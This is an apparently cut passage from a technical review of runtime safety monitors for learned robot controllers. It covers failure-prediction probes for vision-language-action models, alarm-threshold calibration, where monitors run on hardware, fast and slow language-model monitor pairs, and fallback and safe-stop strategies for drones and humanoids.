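A monitor can have a high AUROC without giving early warning, because an alarm raised after a cup has hit the floor still separates failed runs from successful ones. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, built a probe called VLA-TuG to give earlier warnings. They had a large vision-language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, watch the video of each failed run and mark when the mistake became apparent, at a cost of about one cent per failure. They then trained the probe only on the steps up to that moment, reasoning that later steps would teach it to recognize runs that had already failed instead of runs about to fail. On the 218 tasks they selected from LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark, other ways of labeling the steps lowered the early-detection score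 by 24 to 50% on average. On a smaller benchmark, the choice of labeling method mattered much less.

For each decision, VLA-TuG averages the activations from each of two cameras and from the instruction, which gives 6,144 numbers. An LSTM turns these into a failure score. The probe has 6.6 million weights, about 0.2% of the VLA's. It also predicts which of ten types of failure is coming. On new LIBERO-X tasks, its top three predictions included the right type 56 to 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for always naming the most common types.

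Podolinsky and colleagues measure the share of failures caught before they happen, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A monitor that raised alarms at random at the start of runs would score 20 out of 100. On familiar tasks, VLA-TuG scored 67 to 75 in simulation and 48 on a real Kinova arm. On new tasks, it scored 39 to 48 in simulation and 26 on the arm, while SAFE's LSTM version scored 30 to 51 in simulation and 25 on the arm. VLA-TuG's clearest lead was on whole skills missing from its training, where it scored 39 and SAFE scored 30. Neither monitor did much better than chance on new tasks with the real arm, which is a far less encouraging result than an AUROC of 0.78.

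### Monitoring from outside the controller

ReAP, the monitor that Liu and colleagues built, needs no access to the VLA's activations. It uses the camera images and the actions that the VLA proposes, and it has two parts:

- The detector passes each image through DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network whose weights stay fixed. A smaller trained network condenses the output into a short description of the scene and rates the risk of failure.
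- The predictor takes that description and the next few proposed actions, usually ten, and estimates what the description will be afterwards. The detector's risk rating then applies to this predicted scene, so the monitor can flag an action before the robot carries it out.

Both parts learn from successful and failed runs. In a failed run, the target risk rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so that the early steps, when the robot may still be doing well, don't count as failures.

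In one evaluation with a VLA called OpenVLA, 75 of 150 simulated runs failed, and ReAP caught 62 of them. The predictor alone caught 17 of those 62, and the detector alone caught 4. ReAP raised false alarms on 21 of the 75 successful runs. With another VLA, π0, ReAP caught 51 of 60 failures and raised only 3 false alarms in 90 successful runs.

Liu and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. Guessing scores 50%. ReAP averaged 80% in simulation and 80% on three real tasks. With OpenVLA, its score fell from 77% to 68% on new tasks, even though they had set its alarm threshold using successful runs of those same tasks. The other monitors they tested on the new tasks scored 59% to 66%.

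An outside monitor can stay in place when someone replaces the controller. ReAP had a balanced accuracy of 82% on π0 after training on OpenVLA's runs, compared with 87% after training on π0's own runs. A probe would need retraining, because a new VLA has different activations.

The table gives the published figures for all five monitors. The accuracy figures use different measures, so they can be compared only within a row. The size and speed of SAFE come from the version Podolinsky and colleagues rebuilt for their tests. Empty cells mean the researchers gave no figure.

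| Monitor | Size | Training data | Added time | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, Gu and colleagues | 6 to 26 MB | Runs labeled as success or failure | 0.03 to 0.07 ms, RTX 4090 | AUROC 0.81 to 0.82 | 0.77 to 0.78 |
| VLA-FAIL, Seligmann and colleagues | 4 to 29 MB of extra memory | Demonstrations only | 1 to 3 ms, RTX 5090 | Precision and recall 0.77 to 0.94 | |
| Progress probe, Bhardwaj and colleagues | 2,000 weights | Successful runs only | 0.026 ms, RTX A6000 | AUROC 0.91 | 0.90 |
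| ReAP, Liu and colleagues | | Runs labeled as success or failure | 10 ms for the detector, 14 ms for the predictor, A800 | Balanced accuracy 77% with OpenVLA | 68% |
| VLA-TuG, Podolinsky and colleagues | 6.6 million weights, 26.5 MB | Runs labeled with the time and type of failure | 0.12 ms, RTX 4090 | Early detection 48 to 75 | 26 to 48 |

### Setting the alarm threshold

Each of these monitors produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it may go before the alarm sounds. Most of the studies use conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from successful runs that the monitor has not trained on. The simplest form works as follows:

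1. Collect n successful runs and note the highest score in each.
2. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α. The threshold is the k-th score in the list, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 runs and a rate of 5%, k is 95. A new successful run is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100, so it has a 5% chance of scoring above the 95th. SAFE uses a version whose threshold changes during the run.

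The lowest rate that can be set with n calibration runs is 1/(n + 1). Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successful runs for each calibration on their real arm, so they could not set a rate below about 7%. A rate of one in a thousand would take 999 successful runs.

Combining monitors weakens the guarantee on false alarms. In the OpenVLA evaluation above, Liu and colleagues set ReAP's detector and predictor to a 15% false-alarm rate each. Because an alarm from either one counts, the combined rate was 28%.

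#### Bounding false alarms and missed failures together

Conformal prediction of this kind limits only false alarms, and a monitor that never fires would satisfy it perfectly. VLA-TuG therefore has two targets, a false-alarm rate of at most α and an early-detection rate of at least β. For each candidate threshold, Podolinsky and colleagues count the false alarms and early detections on a set of calibration runs. They accept the threshold only if counts that good would be very unlikely with either target unmet. This gives 90% confidence that both hold:

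P(false-alarm rate ≤ α and early-detection rate ≥ β) ≥ 0.9

The test is strict. With 80 successful calibration runs and a false-alarm target of 20%, a threshold passes only if it causes at most 6 false alarms (7.5%). If no threshold passes, the method returns none.

The method often declined to certify an early-detection rate. Podolinsky and colleagues ran 14 experiments on LIBERO-X, with different training data or different tasks held out. With a false-alarm target of 10%, the method could not certify even a 10% early-detection rate in half of them. With targets from 15 to 50%, it certified 7 to 10 of the 14. At a 20% target, the highest early-detection rate it could certify in half of the experiments was 35%.

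On familiar tasks, both targets held in every certified experiment. The guarantee doesn't extend to new tasks, because it assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. Even so, the false-alarm target held on new tasks in 40 to 86% of the certified experiments, depending on the target. It held in 0 to 21% with the simple conformal method and in 0 to 29% with SAFE's time-varying version.

This comparison makes the joint method look better than it is. The joint method's percentages leave out the experiments in which it gave no threshold, whereas the conformal methods always gave one. It also sets higher thresholds, which catch fewer failures. With a 20% target, it had a false-alarm rate of 15.5% on new tasks and caught 37% of failures early. The simple method had a false-alarm rate of 37% and caught 62% of failures early.

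If the simple method aims for 15% and the joint method for 30%, the two perform almost equally on new tasks, with false-alarm rates of about 25% and early-detection rates of about 51%. So joint calibration doesn't make the probe better at telling failures from successes. It does add a margin for error, and it refuses when the probe isn't good enough, which a designer would want to know before deployment.

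### How many alarms are real?

When failures are rare, as in the earlier example of drone crashes, most alarms can be false even if the monitor meets its targets. Take 1,000 runs of which 5% fail, and a monitor that catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of successful runs. It catches 40 of the 50 failures and interrupts about 48 of the 950 successful runs, so slightly more than half of its alarms are false. In general, if a share p of runs fail, the monitor catches a share d of them, and its false-alarm rate is α, the share of alarms that are correct is

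pd / (pd + (1 − p)α)

The result depends heavily on how often the controller fails. The table compares the example monitor with one that has VLA-TuG's average rates on new tasks at the 20% target, again over 1,000 runs.

| Runs that fail | Monitor | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Catches 80%, 5% false alarms | 40 | 10 | 48 | 46% |
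| 50% | Catches 80%, 5% false alarms | 400 | 100 | 25 | 94% |
| 5% | Catches 37%, 15.5% false alarms | 19 | 31 | 147 | 11% |
| 50% | Catches 37%, 15.5% false alarms | 185 | 315 | 78 | 70% |

Alarms therefore become less reliable, and the monitor less useful, as the controller improves. Researchers usually test on sets with many failures, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in service. More than half of VLA-TuG's calibration runs were failures, and with that mix its 20% target guarantees that at least 71% of alarms are correct. If only 5% of runs failed, the same formula would guarantee only about 8%.

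Catching 80% of failures with 5% false alarms is also slightly better than the best result Bhardwaj and colleagues found when they compared several monitors at that false-alarm rate in simulation. The plain version of SAFE caught only 8% of failures by the halfway point of the run, but 77% by the end. SAFE's LSTM version caught 37% by halfway and 72% by the end, and the progress probe caught 19% and 64%. An alarm near the end of a run can still bring a person to help, but it may come too late for the robot to save the task.

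### Do larger judges do better?

Robometer has 4 billion weights and was trained on a large collection of robot videos, while the progress probe has 2,000 weights. After fine-tuning on the same successes and failures as SAFE, Robometer beat the probe in simulation, but not by much. Its AUROC was 0.92 for whole runs, against the probe's 0.91, and 0.83 moment by moment, against 0.79. It also caught 34% of failures by the halfway point, compared with the probe's 19%. On the real arm, it did better than the probe on three of the six tasks, worse on two and equally well on one.

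The plain version of SAFE is far smaller than Robometer, but it beat the fine-tuned Robometer on both simulated AUROC measures. Without fine-tuning, Robometer scored only 0.78 and 0.67. Liu and colleagues also found no advantage for Robometer when they compared it with ReAP's detector. With OpenVLA, the detector and the fine-tuned Robometer both had a balanced accuracy of 74%. With π0, the detector had 84% and Robometer had 83%. The detector took 10 milliseconds per estimate, while Robometer took 109. Robometer also sometimes assigned high progress scores to failed runs.

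A larger vision network inside ReAP didn't help either. With OpenVLA, the detector's balanced accuracy was 76% using the smallest DINOv2 model Liu and colleagues tried and 74% using the largest.

The large model's training seems to matter more than its size. Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted the same kind of progress probe to the activations of several models. A probe on π0.5's activations explained 83% of the variation in progress during successful runs, compared with 76% for the fine-tuned Robometer and 69% for PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0.5 is built. The researchers suggest that learning to produce actions gives a model a better internal record of how a task is going.

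None of this shows what a much larger judge could do, since Robometer is only about the size of π0.5. Podolinsky and colleagues do use a large model, Gemini, to score their probe, treating its labels for when each failure began as correct. But Gemini had access to the whole video after the event. A live judge would have only what had happened so far, and on their real arm a new plan was due every 120 milliseconds.

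### What the small probes depend on

A progress probe needs only 2,000 weights because it reads activations that the VLA, π0.5, has already computed from the camera image and instruction using billions of weights. The VLA's mistakes therefore carry over to the probe. If the VLA mistakes the blue cup for the red one, its activations may look like those of a task that is going well.

Seligmann and colleagues warn that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because its plans agree with each other and its activations look normal. Such mistakes were common in the LIBERO-X runs, where 37% of failures involved acting on the wrong object. On the real arm, only 1% did, and more than half were bad grasps.

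A probe trained on a VLA's confident mistakes may learn to recognize some of them, and SAFE's failure zone suggests that the VLA's activations can reveal a problem that the VLA fails to correct. But the probe can't check the VLA's interpretation of the scene against an independent one. ReAP can, because it processes images through a separate network, but its detector doesn't receive the instruction. If the robot sometimes has to fetch the red cup and sometimes the blue one, the detector can't determine whether the robot is holding the right one.

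The published speeds are also a poor guide to performance on small computers, because nearly all of them were measured on workstation or server GPUs. Some of the monitors would probably run on much smaller hardware. The progress probe's weights take up about 8 KB, and judging by the timings of Cao and colleagues' tiny networks, a 128 MHz microcontroller could evaluate the probe in roughly a third of a millisecond. VLA-TuG doesn't need a GPU either, since it ran in 0.94 milliseconds on four threads of an ordinary CPU. But it would not fit in the roughly 5 MB of memory on NVIDIA's Orin safety island, even with each weight compressed to one byte.

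Running a probe on a separate chip would protect its calculation from a fault in the GPU, but the GPU would still have to send it the activations. If the GPU hangs, the probe receives nothing, and its last score may still look safe. The monitor would need a timer that raises an alarm when activations stop arriving.

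## Where should the monitor run, and how should its computing time be spent?

A neural network can delay a monitor on the same chip even if each has a processor core to itself, because the cores share other parts of the chip and usually an operating system:

- The cache is a small, fast memory for recently used data. A large network keeps reading weights through it and pushes out the monitor's data, which the monitor then has to fetch again from the slower main memory.
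- The cores reach main memory over the same connections, so the monitor's requests can wait behind the network's.
- A general-purpose operating system such as Linux may run other work first. If it crashes, the network and the monitor both stop.

Reserving part of the cache for the monitor helps, but it does not always prevent large slowdowns. *A Simplex Architecture for Intelligent and Safe Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Vivekanandan, Garcia and colleagues, 2016) cites a slowdown of more than 21 times on a chip whose cache was already divided between programs. With that slowdown, a check that normally takes half a millisecond would take more than 10 milliseconds, longer than a full cycle at 100 Hz. Although this case is extreme, a worst-case execution time has to cover such cases.

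### Two boards

Vivekanandan and colleagues, at the University of Kansas, avoided the problem by giving the monitor its own board. Their drone carried an Arduino Due, with one 80 MHz core and no operating system, and an NVIDIA Tegra K1, with four 2.3 GHz cores and a GPU. The Tegra ran the main controller, which was not yet a neural network, although the team planned to add cameras and radar. Twenty times a second, the Arduino does the following:

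1. It reads the basic sensors and sends the readings to the Tegra.
2. It calculates its own fallback command.
3. It waits a limited time for the Tegra's command.
4. It checks that command and sends either the Tegra's or its own to the motors that move the control surfaces.

If no command arrives, the Arduino waits one more cycle before it takes over, so a Tegra crash can leave the aircraft without a fresh command for about a tenth of a second. The Arduino then flies the aircraft while it tries to restart the Tegra.

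The team tested this with the real boards and a simulated aircraft. When they shut down the main controller in mid-flight, the Arduino took over. This early version could detect crashes, late commands and invalid numbers, but not a valid command that would lead the aircraft into danger. Vivekanandan's master's thesis, also titled *A Simplex Architecture for Intelligent and Safe Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, adds limits on altitude, airspeed and the angle at which the wings meet the air. These limits apply to the aircraft's present state, so staying within them doesn't show that the fallback could still recover.

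A second board adds weight and a connection that can fail. Vibration sometimes broke the USB link between the two boards, so the Arduino treats a lost link as a fault and restarts the Tegra. The thesis also describes a version that uses a Pixhawk autopilot as the safety board, which would save weight on a drone that already carries one. The fallback controller was simple, but its first version still contained a division by zero that occurred only for certain sensor readings.

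### Circuits instead of software

The original Simplex designs ran the main controller, the fallback and the switching logic on one processor, so an operating system crash could stop all three. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) moved the fallback and the switching logic onto an FPGA, whose circuits keep working when the processor fails. They tested the design on an inverted pendulum, and it withstood the faults they deliberately caused in the controller and the operating system. They also applied it to a pacemaker.

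Circuits are harder to change than software, so it helps to verify their logic before building them. In *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture* (Bak, 2009), a model checker, which searches a design's possible states for errors, helped to create and verify the switching logic. Software then generated the circuit description from that logic. Power use can also matter. The RTLola monitors peaked at about 2 watts.

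Some chips combine ordinary processor cores with an FPGA, a block of configurable circuits. In *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, Wen and Tan (2026) run one copy of an emergency-stop function on such a chip's real-time core and another on a processor built in its FPGA. Each copy reads the stop signals independently. Because the two processors have different designs, a design flaw is less likely to affect both than in a lockstep pair of identical cores.

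### Restarting the whole computer

A robot with only one processor can sometimes recover by restarting it. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, propose a design that stays safe without requiring the operating system to be correct. Abdi Taghi Abad (2019), in *Safety and Security of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explains how such a recovery works. When a fault disrupts a safety-critical task, the computer restarts, loads a clean copy of its software from read-only storage, and runs the interrupted tasks again. The robot is unaffected if

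detection time + restart time + time to rerun the tasks ≤ time left before the deadline

If the deadline is 100 milliseconds away and the tasks take 5 milliseconds, detection and restart must together take no more than 95 milliseconds. A small microcontroller program might meet that limit, but a Linux computer usually takes seconds to start.

Another version relaxes the deadline with a fallback controller designed around restarts. This controller keeps the robot safe as long as it can update the motors at least once after each restart. Abdi Taghi Abad tried this on an inverted pendulum and a model helicopter. Restarts can also limit an intruder who has taken over the software. The computer calculates how soon the worst possible commands could cause damage and schedules the next restart before then.

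### Two isolated domains on one chip

A hypervisor is software that divides one chip into virtual machines, each with its own operating system. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) used a hypervisor called CLARE to separate a neural network from the monitor that checks it. The network ran on Linux in a "rich" domain, while the monitor, the fallback controller and the code that drives the motors ran in a "safe" domain.

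CLARE gives each domain its own cores, memory and devices, and can also divide the cache and reserve a share of memory bandwidth for each. The network cannot access the motors directly. It writes each command to shared memory, and the safe domain decides whether to use it.

#### The pendulum

The first test used a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to balance a rod hinged to its end. The network had 769 weights and ran on three cores under Linux. The safe domain had one core, 256 MB of memory and a small real-time operating system. Its fallback was a linear controller, and its monitor used an ellipsoid test of the kind described earlier. Every 2 milliseconds, it calculated the index x′Px and applied these rules:

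- If the index reaches 1, the rod is leaving the region from which the fallback can certainly recover, so the fallback takes over.
- The network resumes once the index is below 0.1. The distance between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching back and forth.
- If Linux has not delivered a fresh command, the monitor treats it as a missed deadline and can switch to the fallback.

Nesti and colleagues timed each step 10,000 times:

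| Step | Shortest time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the index | 0.17 µs | 0.38 µs |
| Choose the controller | 0.11 µs | 3.12 µs |
| Read the network's command | 1.69 µs | 3.18 µs |
| Send the state to Linux, run the network and return its command | 289 µs | 3,976 µs |

The monitor itself took a few microseconds at most, but the round trip through Linux varied almost fourteenfold, and the slowest trip left only 24 microseconds of the 4-millisecond control period. Isolation protects the monitor from delays in Linux but doesn't prevent those delays. The 10,000 measurements cover only 40 seconds of operation at one per period, so a longer run could well include a missed deadline.

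Nesti and colleagues show an example in which a strong push sent the pendulum towards instability while the network was in control. The monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the rod, and the network then resumed control. They don't report how often this succeeded over repeated trials.

The monitor also tested only the current state, although the Simplex proof requires predicting where the next command would lead. The researchers accepted this because the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set and the problem never arose in their experiments. They also simulated the fallback from states on the ellipsoid's edge, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and it never failed.

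#### The rover

The second test used an AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled rover, in a corridor about 20 metres long with two turns. The safe domain read a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and reduced its readings to three distances, one ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units turned these into a speed and a turning rate. The rich domain used its camera only to detect a code marking the end of the course.

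The fallback's response depended on which of three zones around the rover contained the obstacle. It limited the speed to 1.5 m/s for the outermost zone and 1 m/s for the middle zone. For the innermost zone, it stopped the rover, and a person had to confirm before the network could resume.

Nesti and colleagues first drove the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, and it stopped before hitting the wall. In a normal run, it finished the course without a safety stop. The network could not command more than 1 m/s, so the speed limits had no effect. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle.

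They then simulated an attack by doubling the network's output. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never driven so fast. The zones slowed it when it came near a wall, and it reached the end without a safety stop. The researchers had kept the side zones small to avoid needless stops in a corridor two metres wide, assuming that the network would not exceed 1 m/s. The attack broke that assumption, so one successful run is weak evidence that the side zones were large enough.

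Communication between the domains was fast, with over 99% of 10,000 round trips taking 10 microseconds or less. The main drawback was the engineering effort. The team had to assign every port and device to one domain, and needed several attempts to build a reliable link between the domains. On the rover, the safe domain also needed two cores and ran Linux with ROS 2, a large robotics software package. The monitor was isolated from the network's software but still depended on millions of lines of other code, which nobody had proved correct.

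Nesti and colleagues did not repeat the tests without the hypervisor, so their timings don't show how much interference it prevented. Both networks were small enough to run on ordinary CPU cores. They note that GPUs shorten the average response but make delays more variable, so a VLA on a shared GPU module would be a harder test.

| Placement | What the monitor still shares with the network | Main cost |
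|---|---|---|
| Same operating system | Cores or memory, and any system crash | Delays that are hard to bound |
| Separate board | Often the sensors and the battery | Weight, wiring and a link that can fail |
| FPGA on the same chip | Power supply and sometimes memory | Power and circuit design |
| Hypervisor | The chip, its memory and its power supply | Configuration, and dividing up the devices |

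For a drone that already has a flight controller, a separate board is probably the easiest choice if the checks fit on it. A hypervisor makes more sense when the monitor needs more memory or there is no room for another board.

### Refining an answer until time runs out

Wherever the monitor runs, it may not have time for every check in every cycle. One solution, used in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (described earlier), is an anytime algorithm, which has a usable answer ready whenever it is stopped. The paper's algorithm starts with a rough answer that can be wrong only by being too cautious, and replaces it each time it completes a more precise one. If the command still looks unsafe when time runs out, the fallback takes over.

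The method can waste time on a pass it never finishes. If successive passes take 1, 2, 4 and 8 milliseconds, a monitor with 10 milliseconds completes the first three in 7 milliseconds and spends the last 3 on a fourth pass it can't finish. Choosing the precision in advance avoids this if the monitor knows how much time it has.

Many monitors cannot produce a rough answer early and then refine it. A neural network usually produces nothing useful until its last layer has finished, and a language model's reasoning may support one conclusion in its first half and the opposite conclusion in its second.

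### Monitoring part of the time

A monitor can also skip some observations and estimate what it missed. Stoller, Bartocci, Huang and colleagues developed this approach for monitoring software. It combines a limit on the monitor's computing time with a statistical model of the program:

1. The engineers set a target, such as 5% of the processor's time.
2. While the program runs, a controller measures how much time monitoring takes. It pauses monitoring when the total goes over the target and resumes it later.
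3. Before deployment, the engineers record complete runs and fit a hidden Markov model. This describes how likely the program is to move from one internal condition to another, and which observations each condition tends to produce.
4. After a gap, the monitor uses the model to calculate how likely it is that the program broke a rule in the meantime. It updates that probability as new observations arrive.

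Suppose the chance of breaking a rule is one in a thousand at each step, and the monitor misses 50 steps. The probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. The next observation is of a kind that appears 60% of the time after a violation and 10% of the time otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to

(0.049 × 0.6) / (0.049 × 0.6 + 0.951 × 0.1) ≈ 24%

The monitor can then spend more of its time on whatever seems closest to breaking a rule.

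Intermittent monitoring works well for faults that leave traces, such as a robot using the wrong map or skipping a step in a procedure, but poorly for collisions, because a drone flying at 8 m/s covers 1.6 metres during a 200-millisecond gap. Engineers would have to add the longest possible gap to the reaction delay in the stopping-distance calculation, and the resulting lower speed limit might outweigh the benefit of the saved computing time. The estimate also depends on the recorded runs, and a retrained controller may no longer behave as the model predicts.

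### A fast monitor with a slow one behind it

Some judgments take seconds no matter how the work is arranged. Around 2024, researchers began pairing a lightweight check that runs every cycle with a large language model that could reason about unfamiliar scenes. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues used such a pair on a delivery drone in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024).

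Their fast monitor only checks whether a scene is unusual. An object detector lists the objects in the camera image and where they are, such as "on the red box". A language model with 110 million weights turns the list into an embedding, a set of numbers that represents the list's meaning. The monitor compares this embedding with those from normal flights and raises an alarm if none is similar enough. On an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, the object detector took 25 milliseconds and the language model took 28.

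After an alarm, a much larger model in the cloud decides whether the unusual object is dangerous and which escape to take. GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average when asked to reason step by step, and GPT-4 took 18.9.

#### What the drone does while it waits

An escape that is available when the alarm sounds may be out of reach 3 seconds later. Sinha and colleagues therefore plan for the wait before any alarm occurs:

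1. In each cycle, the planner computes the normal route and an escape plan to each recovery area, such as another landing site or a place to hover.
2. It requires all the escape plans to begin with the same commands, for as long as the slow model may take to answer. Only then do they split.
3. The normal route must share its first command with the escape plans, so the drone can still follow them if the alarm sounds after that step.
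4. After an alarm, the drone keeps replanning with the waiting time that remains. It can make progress towards its goal only if every escape stays open, so it usually slows down.
5. When the answer arrives, the drone either returns to its route or takes the escape that the model chose.

With the shared beginning, a slow answer limits speed less. In the earlier stopping-distance example, a drone that waited 3.1 seconds for the answer before braking could fly at no more than about 2.9 m/s. If it starts slowing within a tenth of a second of seeing the obstacle, it can fly at the full 8 m/s.

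In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the recovery area that the language model chose. A planner that kept an escape open but ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23%, and one that planned its escape only after the danger was confirmed succeeded in 15%. These simulations allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, less than half of GPT-3.5's average response time in the hardware measurements. The guarantee holds only if the time allowed covers the slowest answer, which is hard to ensure over a radio link. Sinha and colleagues do not specify what the drone should do if the answer is late. A simple solution would be to choose a default escape in advance and take it when the time runs out.

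They also flew a real drone that had to land on a red box. When another drone was already on the box, theirs landed on a blue one. When both boxes were occupied, it hovered in a holding area. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground also set off the alarm, but the language model correctly let the landing continue.

#### What the fast monitor misses

The slow model runs only on scenes that the fast monitor flags. In a simulated driving test with a correct list of objects, the 110-million-weight model caught 69% of the hazards, with false alarms on 5% of normal scenes. Mistral, about 64 times as large, caught 95% with the same false-alarm rate, but took 320 milliseconds per scene on the Jetson instead of 28. In a separate text-based test, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning recognized 89% of the dangerous anomalies. If that rate carried over to the driving test, the fast and slow models together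 would respond to about 61% of hazards with the smaller model as the monitor and 85% with Mistral.

A 5% false-alarm rate is also too high if each alarm calls a slow model that is meant to be used rarely. At 10 checks a second, there would be a false alarm every 2 seconds on average. If the model took 3.1 seconds to answer each one, the drone would spend about 60% of a normal flight waiting. Consecutive images resemble each other, so in practice false alarms would probably come in clusters and the share of time spent waiting would differ. To keep waiting below 1% of the flight, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 3,000 checks.

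#### Running both monitors side by side

Sentinel, another design from 2024, runs its slow monitor whether or not the fast one has raised an alarm, and stops the robot if either raises one. Agia (2026) assigns the monitors to different failures in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a dissertation that includes the work. The fast one, STAC, measures how much the controller's plans change from one decision to the next in order to detect erratic movement. The slow one uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress, based on a video of the run so far, the task description and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds to answer on average. Agia argues that this delay is acceptable because a robot that has stalled or drifted off course usually doesn't need to be stopped at once.

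The combination caught failures that STAC missed. In simulations where robots mostly failed by making no progress, STAC alone caught 44% of failures and the pair caught 93%, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. On a real robot pushing a chair, the researchers recorded 10 successful and 10 failed runs:

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
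| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

The slow monitor needed the video. Given only a single image in a simulated box-closing task, GPT-4o reported every run as a failure, including the successful ones. Agia also notes that Sentinel detects failures as they happen but does not predict them. That may be soon enough for an arm that has stalled, but not for one that is about to drop a glass.

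Both kinds of monitor have since become faster. VLA-FAIL adds 1 to 3 milliseconds per decision, far less than STAC, and Robometer produces a result in 0.1 to 0.55 seconds, though on workstation or server GPUs. The robot still needs a plan for what to do while it waits, because a drone flying at 8 m/s covers 4.4 metres in 0.55 seconds.

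## What should the robot do when the monitor fires, and when may the learned controller resume?

An alarm helps only if the robot has something safer to do than carry on. A rover can brake and stand still. A quadrotor can hover, but its battery will run out, so its fallback has to end in a landing. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, and a humanoid falls if its power is cut in mid-stride.

### What each machine can fall back on

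Braking needs very little. A rover must have working brakes and enough clear ground ahead, but it doesn't need to know where it is.

Drones have more options, which depend on more equipment. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists the autopilot's responses. In Hold, a multirotor hovers and a fixed-wing aircraft circles. Return flies the drone home, and Land brings it down. The more drastic responses are Disarm, which stops the motors at once, and flight termination, which turns off every controller and sets the outputs to preset values that can open a parachute or leave a fixed-wing aircraft gliding. When several faults occur together, PX4 takes the most severe of the triggered responses.

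The fault that sets off the alarm can also disable the fallback. A drone without a position estimate can't fly home or hold its place. According to PX4's *Descend Mode (Fixed-Wing)*, an aircraft that loses its position estimate in Hold or Return switches to Descend, in which it descends without steering toward a particular spot. Version 1.15 of PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* adds that a drone without remote control also needs a height estimate for Descend, and otherwise goes to flight termination. A reply in *Sudden Motor Stop Mid-Air*, a thread on PX4's forum, says that version 1.16 dropped this requirement. A designer therefore needs a series of fallbacks, each relying on less than the one before.

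For a fast aircraft, the fallback can be a single maneuver. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground by rolling and then pulling up in a predefined way.

| Machine | Usual fallback | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rover | Brake and stand still | Working brakes and clear ground within the stopping distance |
| Multirotor | Hover, return or land | Battery charge, a position estimate and clear ground to land on |
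| Fixed-wing aircraft | Circle, pull up or glide down | Airspeed, height and room to turn, plus a position estimate for circling |
| Humanoid | Step to a halt, or fall protectively | Powered joints, balance sensors and fairly flat ground |

### Stopping a humanoid

The emergency stop on a factory arm can cut the power because the arm is bolted down. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a humanoid's emergency stop has to be a controller that keeps the robot balanced until it reaches a "minimum-risk condition". The term comes from car safety, where it might mean pulling over. For the paper's robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 motorized joints, it means standing with both feet on the ground and both arms raised.

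Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a G1 without such a controller after a push or a joint failure. Cutting the power gave the worst results on all three measures: the force of contact, the energy of the moving parts and how hard the joints hit their end stops. Leaving the ordinary walking controller on caused larger contact forces and harder joint impacts than holding a fixed pose.

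A humanoid can't always stop in time, so the monitor has to estimate whether a stop would succeed. Sun and colleagues define this as a probability:

V(x) = P(the fallback brings the robot to a stand in time, without a fall, forbidden collision or joint-limit violation, starting from x)

A state x counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least some threshold α. A network learns to estimate V from simulated stops. Each simulation starts from a state taken from the robot's normal work, triggers the stop, and records whether it succeeds. Stopping is easy from most of these states, so later rounds of training concentrate on those where the network still makes large errors. On the robot, the monitor can then trigger a stop by itself while one is still possible.

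*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) adds a second response. It uses a learned controller for stopping and two networks, one that estimates the probability that the stop will succeed and one that estimates danger from the robot's height, tilt and speed. When someone orders a stop, the robot uses the stopping controller only if both estimates were acceptable at each of the last five control steps, which cover a tenth of a second. Otherwise the robot damps its joints and falls.

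In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recordings of human movement. Stopping became much less reliable above 2 to 3 m/s. In a separate test on states like those used in training, 797 of 16,161 stops would have failed, and the two networks wrongly approved 31 of them. The trade-off was that they also rejected 1,491 stops that would have worked, so about two-thirds of the falls they triggered were unnecessary. With a single control step instead of five, they wrongly approved 114 stops.

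The team also ran 150 trials on a real G1, ordering the stop near the riskiest moment of each of five movements. The robot failed in one to three of 30 trials for each of the three easiest movements, and in 28 of 30 for the hardest. The team didn't record the robot's pose and inferred the falls from the two networks' own outputs, so the trials don't test those networks independently.

### Falling with less damage

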